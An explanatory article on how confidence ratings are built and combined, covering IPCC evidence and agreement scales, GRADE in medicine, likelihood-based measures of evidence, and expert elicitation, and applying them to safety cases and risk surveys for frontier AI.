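# Confidence ratings in expert assessments: how evidence and agreement are rated, combined and applied to AI safety cases

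## What a confidence rating is and what a safety case is

A confidence rating is a label that experts attach to a finding to show how well founded they think it is. The best-known labels come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988. Its authors read the published research on a question, write down what it supports, and add a phrase such as "high confidence" or "very likely". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) draws on this practice for a different kind of document, the safety case, in which the developer of a system argues that it is safe enough to use.

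### One finding, several questions

In 2007 the IPCC warned policymakers that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020, and it gave this statement a rating of "high confidence". An agriculture minister reading this would want to know how probable such a fall was, and might also ask what evidence the figure rested on (such as field trials, crop models or a consultancy report) and whether other specialists accepted it. Probability, evidence and agreement can vary independently. A single model run can produce a high probability that nobody has checked. Specialists can agree on a claim that rests on one old data set, or have plenty of good data and disagree about what it means.

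The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in *Climate change assessments* (2010) and said the passage rested on only a few unpublished studies. It added that the words "up to" arguably make the sentence certain to be true. For example, a fall of 1% would be enough to make it true.

IPCC authors now rate evidence and agreement separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both terms. Authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of whatever supports a finding, which can include theory, measurements, model results and expert judgement. They rate agreement as low, medium or high, based on how far the experts or the literature concur on the finding. This means agreement across the research field,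 which may be much weaker than agreement among the people writing the chapter.

A confidence level combines evidence and agreement into one judgement of how well founded a finding is, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. It is not a probability, which the IPCC expresses with separate likelihood terms. Each term stands for a range: "virtually certain" (99 to 100%), "very likely" (90 to 100%), "likely" (66 to 100%), "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%), "unlikely" (0 to 33%), "very unlikely" (0 to 10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%). With either scale, authors should also provide a traceable account, a written explanation of how they got from their sources to their rating.

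IPCC confidence ratings and likelihood terms both differ from a statistical confidence interval. Suppose a statistician measures yields on forty farms and reports an average fall of 10 to 20%, with 90% confidence. The 90% describes her method. If she repeatedly drew forty new farms and recalculated the interval, about nine intervals in ten would contain the true average. Her formula doesn't account for whether other studies agree, or whether agronomists think forty farms in one valley represent the whole country. IPCC authors weigh these questions, without a formula, when they choose between "medium" and "high" confidence. A likelihood term gives the probability of the outcome itself. Authors may take that probability from statistics, model runs or expert elicitation, a formal procedure for drawing estimates from experts and combining them.

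### How the IPCC came to a common scheme

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate (Working Group I), the effects of climate change and adaptation to them (Working Group II), and ways of cutting emissions (Working Group III). Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance on uncertainty for all three in 2000, ahead of the Third Assessment Report. On their numerical confidence scale, "very high" meant a probability of 95% or more, "medium" meant 33 to 67%, and "very low" meant 5% or less. They also provided four phrases to describe the state of the evidence and expert agreement, from "speculative" to "well established".

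Working Group II followed them closely. Working Group I, whose uncertainties came mostly from statistics and models, developed its own likelihood scale, and Working Group III used no scale. The IPCC (2007) later acknowledged that practice had differed between the groups and between chapters within a group.

For the Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2005) gave authors three scales: one for evidence and agreement, one for confidence and one for likelihood. The confidence scale was still numerical. "High confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so the warning about African harvests was formally an 80% claim. Authors were to use the numerical scales when they had high agreement and much evidence, "or where otherwise appropriate", which gave them wide discretion.

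Working Group I then used mostly likelihood terms, Working Group II used mostly confidence levels, and Working Group III used only evidence and agreement. These differences were reasonable, because it is easier to put a probability on a temperature than on how consumers will respond to a carbon tax, and 22 of the 26 main conclusions in Working Group III's summary for policymakers were qualitative. The InterAcademy Council accepted that a likelihood scale would have been wrong for such statements. But a reader of all three volumes could not compare a "very likely" in the first with a "high agreement, medium evidence" in the third.

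The Council criticized Working Group II more harshly. Many of the 71 conclusions about future effects in that group's summary gave no date or climate scenario. One, rated "very high confidence", was that some future effects of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. Nobody could refute that, and the Council thought a probability added to such a statement meant little. It wanted every group to rate evidence and agreement first, and to use probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence.

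The IPCC was already rewriting its guidance when the review came out on 30 August 2010; the heads of the working groups had met at Stanford in July. The new note followed in November. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2017) lists the differences from the old note. Authors must now base every key finding on a rating of evidence and agreement. The evidence rating, which used to cover only the amount of evidence, now also covers its quality and consistency, and the top term changed from "much" to "robust". Likelihood terms are for findings that already have high or very high confidence.

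The five confidence levels kept their names but no longer had numbers attached, which stopped authors from putting an 80% on a vague sentence. It also removed a way to check the ratings. When "high confidence" meant 8 in 10, someone could in principle have counted years later how many high-confidence findings had turned out right and compared the result with that figure. Mastrandrea and colleagues also left authors some freedom in how they translate evidence and agreement into a confidence level, so two teams with the same evidence and agreement ratings can properly arrive at different levels.

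### What a safety case is

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. ("Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models.) Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system should be used.

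Safety cases developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had once meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. With a safety case, the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases, though most practitioners believe they are effective, and some critics think they create a false sense of assurance.

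Suppose a company wants to release an AI assistant to the public but worries that amateurs might use it to make computer worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves between machines.

| Part of the case | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Releasing the assistant does not pose an unacceptable risk of amateurs making worms with it |
| Sub-claim A | The assistant cannot write a working worm |
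| Sub-claim B | The assistant gives amateurs no useful help in writing their own |
| Side-claim | If A and B are both true, the risk is acceptable, because there is no third way to get a worm out of the assistant |
| Leaf claims under B | B1: its instructions are no better than what a search engine finds. B2: it repairs faulty worm code no better than existing free tools |
| Evidence for A | In 300 attempts on a sealed network, testers never got a working practice worm out of it |
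| Defeater | The testers stopped each attempt after an hour, and a patient amateur could keep going for a week |

The top-level claim is the conclusion the company argues for. The company breaks that claim into sub-claims and keeps splitting them until it reaches leaf claims, which evidence supports directly. Sub-claim A is already a leaf claim, but sub-claim B must be split into B1 and B2.

The side-claim is a stated assumption that makes a step of the argument valid. If T is the top-level claim, the side-claim amounts to "if A and B, then T". T follows logically from A, B and the side-claim, but without the side-claim, A and B could both be true and T false. The step from B1 and B2 to B needs its own side-claim.

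Side-claims are a good place to look for weaknesses in a safety case. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days, through three activities that each have a time limit. The limits add up to seven days only if there is no pause between activities. Once the developer has written that assumption down as a side-claim, a reviewer can question whether it is believable.

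A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. The one in the table casts doubt on the step, because the company can infer little from failures within an hour about what would happen over a week, even if all 300 failures are real. A bug in the scoring software would cast doubt on the evidence, and a working worm posted online by someone who made it with the assistant would contradict claim A.

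Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building safety cases and assessing confidence in them. In this method, an unresolved defeater to A leaves both A and the top-level claim unsupported. The company can investigate and refute the defeater, but if the defeater turns out to be right, the company has to change the assistant or the argument. Some doubts will remain after review. These are called residual doubts, and somebody must explicitly accept them before the system goes into use.

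### Why a yes-or-no claim is not enough

If all the leaf claims in a safety case are true, its top-level claim must also be true, but evidence does not prove the leaf claims. Three hundred failed attempts make it more credible that the assistant cannot write a worm, but they do not prove that attempt 301 would fail. Assurance 2.0 therefore treats a leaf claim as if it were true once the weight of evidence for it passes a threshold. The case reaches the same conclusion, that deployment does not pose unacceptable risk, whether the evidence for its leaf claims barely passes the threshold or far exceeds it, so an executive who reads only the conclusion cannot tell how strong the evidence was.

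In older industries, a standard may set how much assurance work each level of danger requires, as DO-178C does for aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues knew of no equivalent for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough.

One could try to express the degree of belief in a claim as a number from 0 to 1, called a probabilistic confidence. This is easy to confuse with a probability that is part of the claim itself. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer may claim that its system's risk is below that threshold, while a regulator may be only 70% sure that the developer is right. Barrett and colleagues compare the regulator's kind of number to a weather forecaster's track record. If a forecaster's predictions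 of sunshine are right 95% of the time, the 95% describes how reliable the predictions are.

There is also a trade-off between the two numbers. "The system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that deserves little confidence. It is easier to believe the weaker claim that the chance of losses above some large sum stays under some percentage. A developer can always raise confidence by claiming less. Climate authors were tempted to do the same, and in 2005 the IPCC told them not to trivialise their statements just to raise confidence in them.

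Barrett and colleagues proposed showing executives, next to the top-level claim, separate readings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the confidence in the claim. The idea was inspired by Scott Janzwood's 2020 study of how IPCC special reports had used the uncertainty language. Barrett and colleagues use two of the terms differently from the IPCC. Agreement at the IPCC means concurrence across a research field, whereas they want assessors with differing incentives, including outside parties such as regulators, to have reviewed the case thoroughly. Their confidence reading is a probabilistic confidence, expressed as the kind of number that the IPCC removed from its own confidence levels in 2010.

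## How the strength of evidence is rated

IPCC authors rate evidence by its type, amount, quality and consistency. Suppose a team is assessing the claim that hotter summers will cut maize yields, and has only one consultancy report. Most teams would call that limited evidence. Nine more studies would increase the amount tenfold, but if all nine ran the same crop model on the same rainfall records, the team would learn little about whether the model is right. Field trials and laboratory work on what heat does to maize pollen would add other types of evidence. The team would still have to check how well the researchers ran each study (quality) and whether the results point the same way (consistency).

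Mastrandrea and colleagues write that evidence is generally most robust when there are "multiple, consistent independent lines of ...", but they set no minimum number of lines and do not define the lower ratings, "limited" and "medium". Independence matters most because studies that share a method also share its mistakes. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete understanding of how a system works. For example, ten runs of one crop model can agree perfectly and all be wrong for the same reason, while a field trial, if it were wrong too, would probably be wrong for a different reason.

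The traceable account partly makes up for the missing rules. In it, the team should explain which standards of evidence it applied and how it combined or reconciled the different lines of evidence. This gives readers a basis for disagreeing with the rating, although they still cannot recalculate it.

### GRADE, the system used in medicine

Medical reviewers have a more prescriptive system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, has adopted it. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, because the evidence about a drug may be good on survival and poor on quality of life. If they need one overall rating, they usually take the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*

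The design of the studies determines the starting level. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should differ in little else, and the evidence starts at "high". In an observational study, patients or doctors decide, and the people who get the treatment may have been healthier or richer to begin with. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measured, but others will remain. Because of this problem, known as residual confounding, observational evidence starts at "low".

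Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons.

| Reason to lower the rating | What worries the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies may have pushed the results in one direction |
| Inconsistency | The studies found different effects |
| Indirectness | The studies looked at different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question |
| Imprecision | There were few events, or the confidence intervals are wide |
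| Publication bias | Researchers or companies may have left unwelcome results unpublished |

Reviewers assessing publication bias have to guess about studies they cannot see. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable, and of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. Someone reading the journals would therefore have found 48 positive trials out of 51, while the agency counted 38 out of 74.

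Reviewers do not automatically lower the rating by a level when some studies are flawed. If the flawed and the sound studies found much the same effect, the flaws probably did little to distort the results, and reviewers can use all the studies. If the results differ and there is enough sound evidence, they drop the flawed studies. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs appeared to shorten hospital stays by 4.4 days in six trials at high risk of bias, but by only one day in three trials at low risk. The reviewers used only the three better trials and did not lower the rating.

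Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* lists three reasons: a large effect, a dose-response pattern, and confounding that would have worked against the result.

Guyatt and colleagues define a large effect by its relative risk, the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating by one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it by two, because a hidden difference between the groups would have to be very strong to produce such an effect by itself. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which is enough to raise the rating by one level.

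A dose-response pattern, in which more of the treatment goes with more of the outcome, can appear even when the treatment isn't the cause. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to have pancreatic cancer, but heavy smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause.

Confounding works against a result when, for example, doctors give a drug to the sicker patients and those patients still do better. Guyatt and colleagues leave out this reason for rating evidence up in Core GRADE, their simplified version of GRADE.

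### Grading the evidence on HPV vaccination

Henschke, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates*, asked whether vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, reduces that cancer across a population. Randomised trials are poorly suited to effects that take many years to appear, so the reviewers used non-randomised studies, twenty of which covered cervical cancer. Five cohort studies, following a total of about 4.4 million women and girls, gave a pooled relative risk of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.56), meaning that vaccinated women had a 63% lower risk.

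Henschke and colleagues started this evidence at "high" rather than "low", the usual starting point for observational studies. They had assessed most of their studies with ROBINS-I, a tool that already treats residual confounding as a source of bias, so starting at "low" would have penalised the same weakness twice.

The reviewers then lowered the rating by one level for risk of bias. Of six cohort studies on cervical cancer, they considered three to be at moderate risk, two at serious risk and one at critical risk, mainly because of possible residual confounding and selective reporting. Confounding could arise because girls whose families accept a vaccine may also be more likely to go for screening later. One study also adjusted for the publicity around the death of the British celebrity Jade Goody from cervical cancer.

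The size of the effect was also inconsistent across studies. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 88%. Henschke and colleagues did not lower their rating for this. Age at vaccination explains some of the variation. In one study, the relative risk was 0.13 for girls vaccinated at 12 or 13, 0.38 at 14 to 16 and 0.66 at 16 to 18. Every cohort study also found either a lower risk or no cancers among the vaccinated. A stricter reviewer might still have objected, because I² was 69% even among those vaccinated by the age of 16.

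The reviewers took nothing off for indirectness, imprecision or publication bias either. The evidence therefore ended at "moderate", and they concluded that vaccination "probably reduces" cervical cancer. They define the four levels as follows:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is likely to be close to the estimate, but may be substantially different |
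| Low | The true effect may be substantially different from the estimate |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate |

For adenocarcinoma in situ, a rarer precancer, the same reviewers had only three studies. They lowered the rating by two levels for bias, one for inconsistency and one for imprecision. The scale allows a drop of only three levels, so the evidence was rated "very low".

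Guyatt and colleagues think a reviewer who starts at "low" should end at the same level as one who uses ROBINS-I. This only partly holds for cervical cancer. The relative risk of 0.37 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the rating could rise to "moderate". But Guyatt and colleagues also want the estimate to be precise enough to rule out values above the threshold, and the interval runs up to 0.56, so a strict reviewer would keep the rating at "low". For those vaccinated by age 16, the relative risk was 0.20, and the whole interval, 0.09 to 0.44, is below the threshold. That evidence reaches "moderate" as long as the reviewer finds no serious flaws beyond the confounding already covered by starting at "low".

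GRADE leaves much to judgement. Review teams disagree on how many flaws put a study at high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues cite one team that required one flaw, another that required two and a third that required three. Guyatt and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias. The starting levels are also open to dispute. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, mentions a US public health task force that counts prospective cohort studies as "strong" evidence. Climate scientists would get little use from GRADE's starting levels because there is only one Earth, so they cannot run randomised trials on it.

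### Evidence as a change in probability

Several of GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating have something in common. Bias, chance and unpublished trials can all make a useless drug look effective, so positive studies are less surprising than they seem. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if C is false:

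likelihood ratio = P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a weld is sound, and X-rays look clean for 80% of sound welds and 20% of cracked ones. A clean X-ray then has a likelihood ratio of 4. The inspector updates her belief by multiplying her odds by this ratio, so even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If X-rays looked clean for 80% of cracked welds too, the ratio would be 1, and a clean X-ray would not change her odds, even though it is what she would expect from a sound weld.

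People often forget to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example from software testing, where testers use a "test oracle" to judge whether each test result is correct. A developer might cite the oracle's good performance on the previous version of the software as evidence that it works. But if the requirements have changed since then, the oracle could have done equally well on the old version whether or not it can handle the new requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without further information, the evidence has no value.

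Barrett and colleagues describe two other measures. Both compare the probability of the claim before the evidence, P(C), with its probability afterwards, P(C | E):

Keynes measure = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Eells measure = P(C | E) − P(C)

Both measures address the problem that a high final probability can rest on weak evidence. Suppose a second inspector is already 90% sure of a weld because she knows the welder, and a quick check makes her 95% sure. Her check provided much weaker evidence than the X-ray, but someone who saw only the final probabilities, 0.8 for the X-rayed weld and 0.95 for hers, would think her weld had the better test. The first two rows of this table show the difference (the logs are natural logs).

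| Probability before and after | Likelihood ratio | Keynes | Eells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 2.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 to 0.09 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.08 |

The last row shows that the final probability can be low even when the evidence is strong. The evidence is a positive result on a medical test that catches every case of a disease but also comes back positive for 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has only a 9% chance of having it.

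The rise from 0.90 to 0.95 comes last on all three measures, but a different row comes first on each: the rise from 0.90 to 0.99 on the likelihood ratio, the medical test on the Keynes measure, and the X-ray on the Eells measure. The choice of measure matters most for claims that people already believe. When a claim starts at a probability of 0.9, no evidence can score more than 0.11 on the Keynes measure or 0.10 on the Eells measure, while the likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

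None of this covers what the IPCC means by the amount of evidence. Hill (2019) discusses an old point about this from John Maynard Keynes. Suppose someone has drawn two balls from one urn and a hundred from another, and half the balls from each were black. She may give a probability of one half to the next ball being black for both urns, but she has far more evidence about the second. Some Bayesians reply that ordinary probabilities can capture the difference, for example through how much they change with new evidence. If she began with no view about the mix of colours and now draws one more black ball from each urn, her probability that the next ball is black rises to 0.60 for the first urn but only to 0.505 for the second.

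### When a second source depends on the first

The inspector with the clean X-ray now wants a second test. Ultrasound has the same accuracy, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and is independent of the X-ray, so the result of one test doesn't help predict the other among sound welds or among cracked welds. A clean ultrasound multiplies her odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and raises the probability that the weld is sound from 0.80 to 0.94.

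If she instead prints a second copy of the X-ray, it will look clean whether or not the weld is cracked. The second copy's likelihood ratio, given the first print, is 1, so the probability stays at 0.80.

Most real cases fall in between. A second X-ray from the same angle would miss many of the same cracks. Suppose that, among welds that passed the first X-ray, the second looks clean for 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the cracked ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the odds that the weld is sound to 6 to 1 and the probability to 0.86.

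Barrett and colleagues give the general rule, which comes from Bloomfield and Rushby:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises the probability of the claim. The right side is large when E2 would be surprising to someone who knew only E1, but expected by someone who also knew that the claim was true. After the clean X-ray, the inspector should give a clean ultrasound a probability of 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 for a sound weld plus 0.2 × 0.2 for a cracked one). If she knew the weld was sound, she would give it a probability of 0.8. Dividing 0.8 by 0.68 gives about 1.18, which raises her probability that the weld is sound from 0.80 to 0.94.

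The error from treating dependent evidence as independent grows quickly with the number of items. Someone who counts ten copies of the same X-ray as ten independent tests will arrive at odds of about a million to one, when the correct odds are 4 to 1. This is why the IPCC asks for independent lines of evidence and not just many of them.

Henschke and colleagues reviewed 225 studies. Eighteen came from Denmark and seven more combined Danish data with data from other Nordic countries, so some of the same women could have appeared several times. The reviewers checked the place, dates and data sources of every observational study. Where populations overlapped, they included only one study in the pooled estimate, choosing the one with the lowest risk of bias, the largest sample or the longest period.

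Overlap can be harder to spot when the sources look different. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer watches for new kinds of cyberattack by scanning dark web chat groups and reading threat reports that companies share. The reports add most if they reveal attacks that the chat groups miss, and they say that only expert judgement can determine how often that happens. Similarly, the views of experts who learned from the same papers are not independent, which matters when counting how many experts agree.

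### Words or numbers

With a verbal scale, a team can rate field trials, models and theory together without inventing a probability for any of them. But verbal ratings can't be used in calculations, so nobody can work out what two "medium" lines of evidence add up to, or how much "robust" evidence should change a sceptic's mind. The IPCC's scale also doesn't require authors to ask how likely the same evidence would be if their finding were false. Asking that question exposed the weak test oracle.

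Formal measures of evidence strength need probabilities, which someone has to supply. An engineer can estimate how often welds crack by cutting open a few hundred, but there is usually no comparable record for a claim that a new system is safe. Barrett and colleagues say that experts must provide the values and that Assurance 2.0 does not explain how. A result calculated to two decimal places may therefore depend on as much judgement as a rating of "medium".

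*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives one example of failure involving a verbal estimate and one involving numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious worries about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

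In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advised against numbers. They wanted assessors to judge how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and to answer "low", "medium" or "high". This seems a sensible compromise for most claims, since it keeps the most useful question and drops the false precision. Their 2025 report relies more on numbers and has two steps. Assessors first use a measure such as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to check that the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. If it does, they estimate P(C | E), the probability of the claim given the evidence, and use it as their confidence in the claim. If a developer was already 90% sure of a claim, the evidence would have to pass the first step before the developer got any credit for reaching 95%.

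Assurance 2.0 sets no general threshold for passing that step. Barrett and colleagues presume this is because the right threshold depends on the system and on how much harm it could do. A single threshold on the Keynes measure would also run into the upper limit described above. The clean X-ray would meet a threshold of 0.2, but no evidence could meet it for a claim that started at 0.9. Developers therefore have to choose both the measure and the threshold, so two developers could disagree about whether the same test results are enough.

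## How agreement among experts is measured

An IPCC rating of "high agreement" could mean that papers reach the same conclusion, that a team of authors agreed on one sentence, or that surveyed specialists gave similar answers. These kinds of agreement are measured differently, and one can be high while another is low.

### Agreement among whom

Authors judge agreement in the literature by reading the published studies and estimating how far researchers accept the same finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues provide three ratings for this but no percentage that separates "medium" from "high". A team that finds eight papers in favour of a claim and two against must decide for itself whether the two are outliers or the eight all rely on the same flawed data. The team will also miss doubts that specialists never published.

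Agreement within the author team is easier to reach because the authors have to produce a chapter together. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that a group tends to converge on a view once someone expresses it and then become overconfident in it. Authors can also stay too close to the numbers in an earlier version.

The IPCC guidance suggests that each team member write down their own assessment of the uncertainty before the group talks. Suppose five authors would privately give a claim probabilities of 30, 50, 60, 60 and 90%. If the most senior author opens the meeting with "about 60", the others may settle close to that, and the team may never hear why one of them thought 30. If all five write down their answers first, the team can discuss the differences and see later who changed their mind. The guidance also tells teams to allow time to review such changes, and to decide early which questions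 they may need to report a range of views on instead of a collective one.

Experts who review someone else's numbers can anchor on them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tested this by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer.

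Asking outside experts takes more work, but it can produce a separate answer from each expert, so readers can see the spread. (This is separate from the outside review that Barrett and colleagues call "agreement".)

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

In the Delphi method, experts answer a set of questions anonymously and give their reasons. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts may then revise their own. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers are close enough. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons for using this method: experts can learn from each other with less pressure to conform or to defer to famous colleagues, and the rounds remove disagreement that arose only because people understood a definition differently.

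Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a patient amateur could get a working computer worm out of a new AI assistant. In the first round they answer 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60%. The expert who said 60% explains that she has watched a beginner do it with a similar system. After reading this, the panel answers 15, 20, 25, 30 and 50%. The median has risen from 10 to 25%, and the gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 55 points to 35. These experts moved because of evidence, but they could have given the same answers just to be closer to the group. Readers need the experts' written reasons to tell which happened.

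*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on AI futures from 2014 to 2024, covering subjects that include health care, manufacturing and general capabilities.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant in which the experts talk to each other. They first investigate the question and answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then estimate again alone. The organiser aggregates the second set of answers, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) offers some support for the discussion step, citing studies in which structured discussion made teams of human experts better at forecasting.

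Under IDEA, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. For example, an expert might give a range of 10% to 40%, a best guess of 20%, and 80% confidence in the range. An expert who gives the same range with only 50% confidence is much less certain. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

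Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers. Their simulation picks one expert at random, draws every value from that expert's distributions, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. Because it doesn't average the experts' answers, the results still contain both views if two experts disagree by a factor of ten.

### 272 experts on AI risks

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks from AI over the next five years. Each expert rated only the risks in areas they claimed to know, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 (environmental harm) to 163 (lack of transparency).

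For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers and the reasons others gave.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no additional measures. Five risks stayed above 10% even with what the survey called pragmatic mitigations. The table shows the five risks that had the highest average severity without additional measures.

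| Risk | Experts in this area | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% interval for the average | Approximate standard deviation of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 27 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 20 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 29 points |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 29 points |
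| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 20 points |

The intervals describe the uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers varied far more. The last column roughly estimates that variation from the intervals, assuming that everyone who claimed the expertise answered. For dangerous capabilities, half the width of the interval is 4.75 points. Dividing that by 1.96 and multiplying by the square root of 120 gives a spread of about 27 points. Since nobody can answer below 0%, a spread that large around an average of 21.5% means that many experts were well below the average and a few were far above it. Saeri and colleagues write that the experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give to catastrophe.

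Experts in the study also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. For these ratings, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it. Vulnerability ratings met this test 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable" (5), but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable" (3). Part of this gap probably comes from the scale. A median of 5 requires about half the experts to answer 5, which is already close to the 60% requirement, while a median of 3 can occur with very few 3s.

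Experts also disagreed for different reasons, which an agreement rating of "low" would not distinguish. Disagreements about who is exposed to a risk are largely factual, and better evidence could settle them. Disagreements about whether companies that supply computing power should bear responsibility for what others do with it are mostly about values, and more data would not resolve them.

The averages may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each rated the risks they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35% for the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, but they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe,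 such as 800 million deaths.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps criminals. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the experts estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. They made these estimates for AI systems at five levels of skill, each defined by the hardest task the system could solve in a set of hacking tests. The model had ten factors, so each expert could have to make 50 sets of estimates. Superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds of estimates.

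The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For quantities, they also disagreed more when the imagined AI system was more skilled. This may partly be because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. When the researchers combined everything into a total risk, a minority of very high values pulled the mean above the middle half of the results.

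Murray and colleagues also checked whether outliers knew they were outliers. An expert who is far from the group should arguably give a wide range, since so many informed people disagree. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A low value may mean that an expert is overconfident or that they know something the others don't, but the correlation doesn't show which.

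Some of the spread may not have been disagreement. One expert's value for a world with AI was only a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because the expert did not take the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five skill levels.

The researchers then put the same questions to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the role of five different cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates differed from those of the human experts by 6% on average and by at most 15%. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Together, these differences could make the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model's.

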